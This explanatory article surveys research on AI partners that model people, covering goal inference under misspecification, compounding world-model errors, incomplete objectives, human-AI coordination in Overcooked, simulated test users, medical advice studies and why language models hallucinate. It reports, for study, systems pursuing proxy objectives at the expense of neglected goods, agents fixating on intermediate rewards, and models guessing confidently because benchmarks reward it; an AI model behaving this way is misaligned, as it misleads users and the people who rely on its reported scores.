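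A wrong β doesn't change the ranking because it scales all of the person's preferences by the same factor. It can still cause trouble when the partner has to weigh a preference against something else, such as the annoyance of answering a question. The second row covers a wide range of human error, but it leaves out the cook whose butter was behind the milk, because she never took the spread she liked best.

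The last row is the most worrying, because nobody knows a person's discount factor exactly. The 2022 paper covered only whether the partner's conclusions would be exactly right, which left open the possibility that a slightly wrong discount factor does only slight damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the damage can be large in the worst case. It measures how differently two reward functions rank plans, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones, with unrelated reward functions scoring about 0.5. If the partner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world, there is no guarantee that the reward function it infers will score below 0.5 when compared with the person's real one.

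The reason is that large rewards and penalties can cancel out. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 90 at one step and a penalty of 100 at the next. For someone with a discount factor of 0.90, the two add up to zero, so they don't affect what she does and a partner cannot tell from her behaviour whether they are there. If her discount factor is really 0.91, they add up to −1. If the amounts were a million times larger, this mismatch would outweigh everything else she cares about.

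Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be dangerous. A cook who takes margarine 50.1 per cent of the time and one who takes it 49.9 per cent of the time are almost impossible to tell apart, but they have opposite preferences. Confusing them does little harm if they hardly care which spread they get, although this measure would still give the mistake the maximum score of 1. The mistake is serious if they have strong preferences but choose carelessly.

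Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by squared distance. A cook who slightly prefers margarine to butter, by 0.01, is very close by this measure to one who prefers butter by 0.01, but they would buy different things. Cooks who prefer margarine by 1 and by 100 are far apart but would buy the same thing. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one reward function fits the data best is rarely true, and that nobody has shown that log-concavity usually holds.

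The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward function, including those with enormous hidden rewards. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and, in their experiments, leave only one number unknown. Skalse and Abate agree that a shorter list of possible goals may restore some guarantees, but the list has to include what the person wants. The safety of goal inference therefore depends largely on which goals the designer rules out before the partner observes anyone.

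### How small prediction errors add up

A partner that knows exactly what the cook wants can still plan badly if it is wrong about what its actions will do. The simulation lemma gives an upper limit on the harm this can cause. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Lobel and Parr found the exact limit in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

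Suppose that each step of a plan earns a reward between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ, the whole plan can be worth at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The same figure gives a rough idea of how many steps ahead matter. Suppose also that the world model gets the rewards right but misplaces up to a share p of the probability at each step. It might, for instance, give a dish a 98 per cent chance of coming out well when the real chance is 97. The partner's estimate of the plan's value can then be wrong by at most

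1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The proof measures how much the predicted future overlaps with the real one. After one step the two share at least 1 − p of the probability, and after t steps at least (1 − p)^t. When p is 1 per cent, the overlap is at least 90 per cent after ten steps but may be only 37 per cent after a hundred. The partner is right about the overlap and, in the worst case, as wrong as possible about the rest.

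An error in modelling a sourdough starter can reach this limit. Suppose the starter is worth 1 to the cook for each day it stays alive, and γ is 0.99. The partner's world model assumes that a starter fed daily never dies, but it actually has a 1 per cent chance of dying each day. The partner values the plan of feeding it at 100 when the plan is really worth about 50, so an error of one percentage point in the daily chance of death doubles the estimate.

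| Probability misplaced at each step | Largest error looking about 10 steps ahead | Largest error looking about 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 5% | 31% | 83% |

The table gives each error as a share of the most any plan could be worth. A partner that looks ten times as far ahead needs a world model about ten times as accurate to get a similar guarantee. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that misjudging the rewards does less damage. If the partner misjudges each step's reward by up to 0.01 and gets everything else right, the error is at most 1 per cent however far ahead it looks.

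The original lemma was more pessimistic, allowing an error of 99 out of 100 for the starter. Its proof allows the world model to misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step, and these errors eventually add up to more than 100 per cent.

Choosing between plans can double the loss, because the partner may underrate the best plan and overrate the one it picks. With a 1 per cent error per step and a partner that looks ten steps ahead, the chosen plan could fall short of the best one by about 17 per cent of the maximum. At a hundred steps, the possible shortfall is over 99 per cent, so there is no real guarantee that the chosen plan will be any good.

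Most real errors will do less harm than this, because some cancel out and others concern things that don't affect the goal. However, the limit requires p to hold in every situation the plan might lead to, and designers usually measure average accuracy on data they already have. The survey describes a second version of the lemma that starts from that data and adds a term for how much the new plan differs from the behaviour that produced it. A partner that has learned from a cook's weekday dinners might predict those very well and still be badly wrong about a wedding banquet.

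The limit is already exact, so a better proof cannot improve the guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from how designers train world models.

### When the objective leaves something out

Optimizing an incomplete objective can do good at first and harm later. Suppose the recommender from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which optimizes only for revenue and engagement, replaces a chronological feed that scores well on diversity and well-being but poorly on revenue and engagement. As before, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

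| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total the system counts | Total the designer values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, the neglected goods are plentiful, and raising the counted ones takes little of the shared resource. Cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of that resource, and raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses only 3. Both the system and the designer gain from the exchange. Past the even split, the designer loses more from the neglected goods than she gains from added revenue or engagement. The system's score keeps rising, so a designer who watches only that score will not notice that she has started to lose.

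If the system settles, every neglected good ends up at its minimum, since the system could trade anything left over for a slightly higher score. The designer's loss is unlimited only if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must, roughly, eventually become impossible or undesirable, as it does, for example, when the goods contribute separately and each adds less value per unit of resource as it grows. Second, at least one neglected good must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

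The recommender shows why the second condition matters. None of its goods can fall below zero, so the total never drops below 14.1. If the objective omitted only well-being, the other three goods would end up at about 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3, which is better than the 16 the designer started with. An omission is most dangerous when the missing good can fall to an intolerable level, as a guest's safety can.

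Rewarding the wrong thing can be as harmful as leaving something out. In the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a reward for the intermediate step keeps the agent there even when it is only a twentieth as large as the reward for the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent would go a very long time without any reward, so it gets more on average by staying at the intermediate step.

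Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider several remedies for omissions. One is to make the system hold the neglected goods constant. This prevents the harm, but in the recommender it also prevents any improvement. Diversity and well-being, fixed at 7 each, use up 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement have to stay at 1 each. Goods that nobody has thought to list are also hard to protect this way.

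The designer can instead update the objective regularly. At each review, she tells the system to pursue the goods that would currently add the most value per unit of resource, and she steps in before other goods become scarcer. This works if the system changes things slowly enough for her to react, accepts her updates, and does not waste resources. If it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

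Combining the two remedies gives the best result. At each review, the designer tells the system to trade the scarcest good against the most plentiful one and leave the rest alone. Trading revenue against diversity gives 5, 1, 5 and 7, for a total of 18. Trading engagement against well-being then gives 5 of each, the best possible outcome. The designer never has to write down the full objective, but she has to know which good is scarcest at each review. For an AI partner, that means knowing what the person currently lacks most, which still requires a good model of that person.

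### What "accurate enough" depends on

None of these results gives a minimum accuracy for a model. Suppose a kitchen assistant slightly misjudges how much salt the cook likes, misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step, and has an objective that ignores food waste. It can probably still help with tonight's soup, because the plan is short, the cook will taste the soup before serving it, and little food can be wasted in one pot. If the cook lets the same assistant plan and buy the household's food for a year, it has time to fill the freezer with food nobody wants, and its predictions about what will keep may be very wrong.

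Designers therefore have options besides making the models more accurate. They can keep plans short, have someone review the objective often, and limit how hard the partner pursues it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several papers, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, that discuss this last option as a way to reduce the risk from flawed objectives. Designers can also narrow the list of goals the partner considers, but leaving out the person's real goal makes matters worse.

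Checking whether a particular partner meets the conditions is harder. The designer would need to know c, the largest prediction error in any situation the partner might reach, and what the objective leaves out. She can estimate some of these quantities for a small explicit model like the ones in these papers, but she has no direct way to look them up for a language model.

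## Why do AI partners that pass tests fail with real people?

Testing an AI partner properly requires people, who are expensive to recruit and behave inconsistently. Designers therefore often use stand-ins, such as copies of the partner, programs that imitate human players, or language models playing customers. A partner that does well with these stand-ins may do badly with people because of distribution shift, a mismatch between the conditions a system meets in training or testing and those it meets in use.

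Suppose a shop's AI assistant settles 95 per cent of requests from customers who give every detail at once and 50 per cent of requests from customers who don't. If nine in ten test customers give every detail at once, the assistant scores 90.5 per cent on the test. If only three in ten real customers do, the same assistant settles 63.5 per cent of real requests. A designer who knew the real mix of customers could correct the score for it, but not for customers who do things that no test customer did, because the tests contain no information about them.

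### Partners trained with copies of themselves

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing with copies of itself. Programs trained largely this way have done impressively against human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that cooperation is different. In a competitive game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent gains when the opponent blunders. In one of their examples, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In the cooperative version, the program chooses a branch that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

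They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it on a dish to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. One of the five kitchens is so cramped that the chefs easily collide, and in another neither chef can make a soup alone.

The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a small population of agents that played with one another. They trained a third kind with a human model as its partner. To build this model, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a neural network to imitate the players in some of those games. They trained a second network to imitate the players in the remaining games and used it as a test partner.

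The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. With the test partner, they struggled to match even the imitation agent, which had learned only to copy people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher with them than either rival in three kitchens, and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues had discarded 41 games, many because the person was mostly getting in the agent's way to see what would happen. The difference from self-play was statistically significant without those games (p = .01) but fell just short when they were included (p = .06).

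In these games, the self-play agents seem to have failed because they had learned habits their human partners didn't share. In one kitchen, they had learned to use only the top pot, and they stood waiting for soup from it while their partners filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often let its partner choose the route.

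People also learned the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, for example by staying out of a corner that an agent kept passing through. The imitation used in the simulations could not learn during a game. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the self-play agents did relatively better with people than the simulations had predicted.

Their results also show how an agent can fail when its human model is wrong. They built another agent that used a human model to plan its moves, and it did well when that model was an exact copy of the test partner. When they gave it the other imitation, the two chefs often got stuck repeating the same moves and earned little or nothing, even though both imitations came from recordings of people in the same kitchens. However, the researchers had removed all randomness from both players to make planning feasible, which made loops harder to escape.

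### More varied practice partners

One possible remedy is to train the AI with a wider range of partners. Fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, does this without recordings of people. It trains several agents separately, saves copies from early in training, when they are still unskilled, as well as from the end, and then trains a new agent to work with all of them.

These practice partners differ in skill and habits, but they all play for the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person with a different goal. In its version of the game, this person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, but the agent adds onions anyway, producing mixed soups that earn nothing. The proposed remedy is to include practice partners with different preferences, even ones that lower the score.

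*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) focuses on conventions, which are settled ways of sharing work, such as which direction to walk around a kitchen. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner. The evidence that it is better than an expert is thin (p = .045) and comes from one kitchen. In *CooT* (2025), the agent instead learns to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner while they play.

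### What people think the AI is doing

Practising with varied partners prepares an agent for different behaviour, but people also watch their partner and act on what they think it is trying to do. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, built an agent that accounts for this. In their game, a person and an agent move around a grid and cannot talk. Each can reach a star or a triangle, and they score only if both reach the same shape.

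The researchers first trained a network on people's recorded moves. It correctly predicted 79 per cent of new players' moves, compared with 45 per cent for a program that assumed people take the shortest path. They then added a model of the person's beliefs, in which the person uses Bayes' rule to guess the agent's goal from its moves.

Here the roles in goal inference are reversed. The person infers the agent's goal, and the agent can choose moves that make it easier to guess. In one layout, the agent began by moving up to signal that it preferred the star, and 10 of 12 people also went to the star. In the same layout, a self-play agent moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people ended up with the same shape as the agent.

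Yu and colleagues compared five designs with 400 people. The agent that modelled beliefs did best, and much better than one that modelled only behaviour (p < .0001). Fictitious co-play and the behaviour-only agent did not differ significantly, so in this game varied practice partners were about as useful as a model built from human data.

In simulations, modelling beliefs as well as behaviour helped only if the simulated person tried to read the agent's intentions. It raised the average score from 0.66 to 0.77 with a person who did, and lowered it from 0.63 to 0.58 with one who didn't. The success with real people suggests that many of them were trying to read the agent's intentions, which is easy to do on a small grid with two possible goals.

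Designers can also help people predict the agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate program on games that an Overcooked agent played with itself and with other AI agents. When the agent played with a person, the program predicted the agent's next three actions and showed them on the screen as arrows and icons. The 87 participants saw these predictions, random ones or none.

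The predictor was usually less accurate with people than in the offline test, where the agent's partners were other AI systems. The comparison covered ten scenarios, with two agents each in five kitchens. The paper's text reports eight falls in accuracy, but its results table shows seven falls and three rises, of about 3, about 4 and 0.14 percentage points. The largest fall was from 76 to 60 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people behave in more varied and random ways than AI partners, and so create situations missing from the training data. The agent's own moves also depend on its partner, since a person in its way can force it to change its route.

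The predictions still raised team scores in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, the work divided naturally, so the two chefs rarely got in each other's way. A partner can therefore be much less accurate with real people and still be useful, especially when the person can see and ignore a wrong prediction.

### Language models as test users

Developers now test many conversational agents with simulated users. One language model receives a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and plays the customer while another plays the agent. This partly resembles self-play, because the two models were trained in similar ways.

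In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent with 451 people and 31 simulated users. Both groups played the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used set of airline and shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. It scored higher with most general-purpose language models than with people. It scored lower with four language models trained to imitate users or sound human, but the researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

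The simulated customers were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 29 per cent and 15 per cent of people's messages. A simulated customer may open with her full name, email address, order number and order date, while a real one just asks for help with a return. An agent tested this way gets little practice at finding out missing details. Training it with simulated users as well may teach it to rely on details that real customers leave out.

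The benchmark's scoring is another difficulty, because it counts a task as successful only if the final database matches a fixed answer. People judged 71 per cent of the tasks that failed under this rule to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. They could not see the database, so some of their judgements may also be wrong. But the 63.6 per cent does not measure how many customers were happy with the help.

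Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the simulated user could raise the same agent's success rate from 67 to 76 per cent. They then recruited people to try 18 of the shopping tasks, covering every level of difficulty. With Americans, the agent succeeded only 39 per cent of the time on tasks it had completed in three out of five attempts with a simulated user, and 31 per cent of the time on tasks it had failed in all five. Chance may explain part of the gap between zero and 31 per cent, since an agent that completes a task a fifth of the time will still fail five attempts in a row about one time in three.

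The simulated users also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time with real speakers of Standard American English and 39 per cent of the time with real speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52 and 33 per cent, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The success rate with simulated users was off by an average of 12 percentage points for Standard American English and 20 for African American Vernacular English. A developer who looked only at the simulated score would miss both the lower success rate and the larger error for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

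### Why simulated users behave like assistants

Developers train language models to be helpful and to finish tasks, and the models seem to keep behaving this way when they play the person being helped. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this "assistant bias" in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They showed language models 735 real conversations that users had broken off after eight exchanges, and asked after each exchange whether the user would continue. GPT 5.4 predicted that the user would give up in only 26 per cent of the conversations. A simulated user with the same bias would keep going until the agent succeeded, so the agent would get credit for a task that a real customer would have abandoned.

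To look for the bias inside a language model, the researchers had it reflect on each of 720 conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They averaged the difference in its internal activity between the two roles. Adding this average difference to the model's activity as it wrote, which they call steering, made its messages shorter and more casual. They then tried steering on simulated students who were supposed to struggle with maths problems.

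| Share of messages containing | Real students | Simulated students | Simulated students, strongly steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Without steering, the simulated students asked twice as many questions as real students did and rarely misunderstood anything. Testing a tutoring program on them would rarely show how it handles the students who most need a tutor, those who have misunderstood something and don't know it. Strong steering brought misunderstandings close to their real rate, but it pushed doubts and mistakes far above theirs. It also made the simulated students less like the particular students they were meant to represent. These results come mainly from one small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and another language model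 labelled the messages.

Telling a simulator how people behave does not necessarily make it more realistic either. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a description based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

Developers could try to screen out poor simulators, but the screening tools can also miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) put ten faults into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal or telling the user to approve broken work. Three sets of checks adapted from earlier studies each caught only five or six. On all three sets, simulated users that approved broken work even got higher combined scores than the unaltered ones. None of the sets caught a simulated user that favoured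 one agent, although the favouritism changed how the agents ranked. The researchers' own checks caught all ten faults, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

Simulated users are still useful for comparing many agents cheaply. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers then test the agents with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. Agreement among several simulated users is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the simulated users may all share the same bias.

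### Medical advice that does not get through

An AI partner that can produce the right answer on its own can still fail if the person using it doesn't come away with that answer. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use.

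| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the language models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used a language model did no better than the control group. They often left out important symptoms, and the language models answered without them. The language models often did mention a relevant condition, but they mentioned wrong ones too, and people didn't reliably pick out the right one. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

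When the researchers gave a scenario directly to a language model, it received all the relevant facts at once. A patient has to decide which facts are relevant, and she needs a doctor partly to help with that. An AI partner that answers her incomplete description as if it were complete is in effect assuming that she already knows what is relevant. Tests with simulated patients did not reveal this problem, because their results did not predict how real people would do.

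The language models in this study date from 2024, and the participants were acting out an illness. Newer systems may ask better questions, so the size of the gap could be quite different today. But even a recent high score on medical test questions does not measure whether a system asks users the questions it should.

### Changes in the world

Distribution shift can come from the world as well as from people. In Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan experiment, the shortest-path network, which went off course after a few detours, had trained only on trips that followed the best route. A taxi on the wrong street was therefore outside its training, just as a person filling the bottom pot was outside the self-play chefs' training. A test on ordinary trips would never have put the taxi on a wrong street.

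The network trained on random wanderings had examples of taxis in far more unlikely places. It also did better on the compression test and in Beckmann and colleagues' analysis, so varied training data seems to have produced a better world model.

Richens and Everitt proved a related result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). A causal model represents what affects what, and so what will happen if someone intervenes. Suppose an oven has a light that goes off when the oven is hot. An assistant can do well for years by putting the pizza in whenever the light is off. When the bulb fails, the assistant will put the pizza into a cold oven unless it knows that the light depends on the heat and not the other way round.

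According to the theorem, any agent that chooses well under a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the things its success depends on. The closer its choices are to the best possible, the more accurate that model must be.

The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose baking is worth 1 if the oven is hot and −1 if it is cold, and waiting is worth 0. Someone tells the assistant that there is a chance q that the oven has been disconnected and is certainly cold. Otherwise, it is hot with some probability h, which only the assistant knows. Baking is then worth

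(1 − q)(2h − 1) − q

An assistant that chooses perfectly switches from baking to waiting when this reaches zero. If it switches at q = 0.375, then h must be 0.8. An observer can then remove the bulb and repeat the test. If the assistant knows the bulb is gone and still switches at 0.375, it is treating the light as having no effect on the heat. With enough such changes, the observer can work out both the probabilities and the direction of cause and effect.

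The main theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and that its decision doesn't alter the conditions its reward depends on. The second assumption excludes most work with people, since an AI partner's actions usually change what the person does next. *General agents contain world models* later covered agents whose actions change their surroundings, but it concerns success across many goals rather than under changed conditions.

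The theorem also assumes the robustness that a designer would like to establish. It shows that a robust partner must have a causal model, but it gives no assurance about a partner that has only passed tests under ordinary conditions. It doesn't provide a way to train a robust partner or to choose which changes to test. The choice of changes matters because an assistant that copes with every possible fault in the oven may still be unable to represent a cook who is wrong about which cupboard holds the salt.

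## Why do AI partners state falsehoods?

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of text and learns to give high probabilities to what people wrote. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid falsehoods.

Software that predicts text well can still write falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is helpful, because the person typing knows what the woman ate. If the same software writes the whole sentence on its own, the lunch it describes almost certainly never happened. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination.

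Language models repeat some of the mistakes in their training text, but Kalai and Vempala's result holds even for text without errors.

### Facts that appear only once

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate the tuna sandwich. Suppose the training text contains a million posts about lunches, and half of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. According to a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of reports that appear only once is a good estimate of the share of future reports that will be new. About half of future posts should therefore describe lunches missing from the training text.

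A calibrated language model has to reflect this, because calibration means that the pieces of information it produces with a given probability are, on average, about that common in real text. About half of the lunches it describes will therefore be new, and it cannot distinguish the new lunches that really happened from those that didn't. With 100 dishes, 1,000 restaurants and 100 reasons for choosing them, there are ten million possible lunches for every real one, so nearly all the new ones it describes will be false.

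Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

share of false statements ≥ share of once-only facts − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. For the million posts and a perfectly calibrated language model, the limit is 0.5 − 0 − 0.00003 − 0.007, or about 49 per cent.

A language model could avoid all these falsehoods by repeating only the posts it has seen. But half of real posts describe a new lunch and the model never would, so it would be badly calibrated. Pretraining tends to correct such miscalibration, because when a model gives a group of statements too much or too little total probability, correcting the total improves its predictions.

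In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to systems that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compared writing true statements with the easier task of sorting an equal mix of true and false ones. Any language model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The share of falsehoods the model writes is at least about twice its error rate at sorting.

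Suppose a fifth of the true birthdays in the mix are new to the system and it rejects them all. True statements make up half the mix, so it misjudges a tenth of it, and doubling that gives 20 per cent. In the paper's example, a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, so the system should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. That figure is exact only for very large training sets. The full formula gives a minimum of about 8 per cent for a million training examples and 18 per cent for a hundred million.

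Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

### Facts the argument does not cover

The argument does not apply to facts that follow a rule, such as sums, or to facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries. It also does not explain why language models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, since authors and publishers mention real ones repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

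Counting letters is another case of poor representation. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. An incoherent world model, like the poorer of the two Manhattan maps, can also produce false statements even when there is enough data.

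The limit also depends on the assumption that no unseen fact is far more common than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the limit weakens as the training text grows and eventually guarantees nothing.

Even where the argument applies, it covers only pretraining. Someone could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but it would never state a falsehood. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

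### Why later training leaves errors in place

Later training could teach a language model to hold back when it is unsure, and the information needed for this often exists. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers could detect a model's false statements from its internal activity or from its answers to further questions. But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage models from holding back.

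Developers compare versions of a system on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade answers on a ten-point scale. A passable answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6 points, while one that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

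Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth p on average, so any guess with some chance of success beats "I don't know". Even a random birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average value of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, so guessing raises the expected score only if the system's confidence is above t. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess at 60 per cent confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. "I don't know" scores 0 in every column of the table.

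| Chance of being right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Costs 3 (t = 0.75) | Costs 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with two OpenAI systems and SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older system, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2 per cent of the questions and got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both systems that only right answers counted and that they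 should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini stopped declining questions and got 21.8 per cent right, compared with 20.2 per cent for o4-mini.

The researchers propose that each benchmark question state how it will be scored, as some school exams do. They also tested a remedy on four other systems, in which the system answers twice and says it doesn't know if it judges that the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 per cent but also lowered its right answers from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the remedy improved all four systems' scores at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero, where the system picked the better of its two answers.

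This experiment shows which version of a system would win under the new scoring, but not how a system trained under that scoring would behave. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing this, because it rewarded language models during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward determined how much accuracy the models lost in exchange for fewer errors.

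### Would better scoring be enough?

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the system's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a system is 90 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering would gain 0.6 points on average at the system's stated confidence, but it actually loses 0.6. All four systems in the 2026 experiment were overconfident. Without the remedy, their average scores were below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, worse than if they had always answered "I don't know", even though the questions stated the penalty.

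*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks reward guessing, and adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Many developers use these ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. The reward model learns the same preference, which changing the benchmarks would not remove.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary conversation users rarely specify how confident a system should be before it answers, and that some errors do more harm than others. For example, a false weight limit for a lift matters more than a made-up meaning for an acronym. An AI partner therefore has to use its model of the user to estimate how much harm an error would do. A cook whose guest has a nut allergy may welcome a guess at 60 per cent confidence about which wine goes with pizza, but she would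 not want one about whether the pesto contains nuts. If the partner doesn't know about the allergy, it may treat the two questions alike.

The scoring rule also leaves out other useful responses, such as omitting a doubtful detail or asking what the person means. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their framework cannot count this as an error, because nothing in the question shows what the user meant.

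Searching the web helps when the answer is there to find. When the search fails, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

### How often current systems are wrong

A rate of false statements means little without the share of questions the system declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues ran the four systems on SimpleQA in February 2026, and their published scores show both. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card (the developer's report on how it tested the system) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for a multilingual test of facts. The website Live in the Future reports a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems.

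| System | Test | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | SimpleQA | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
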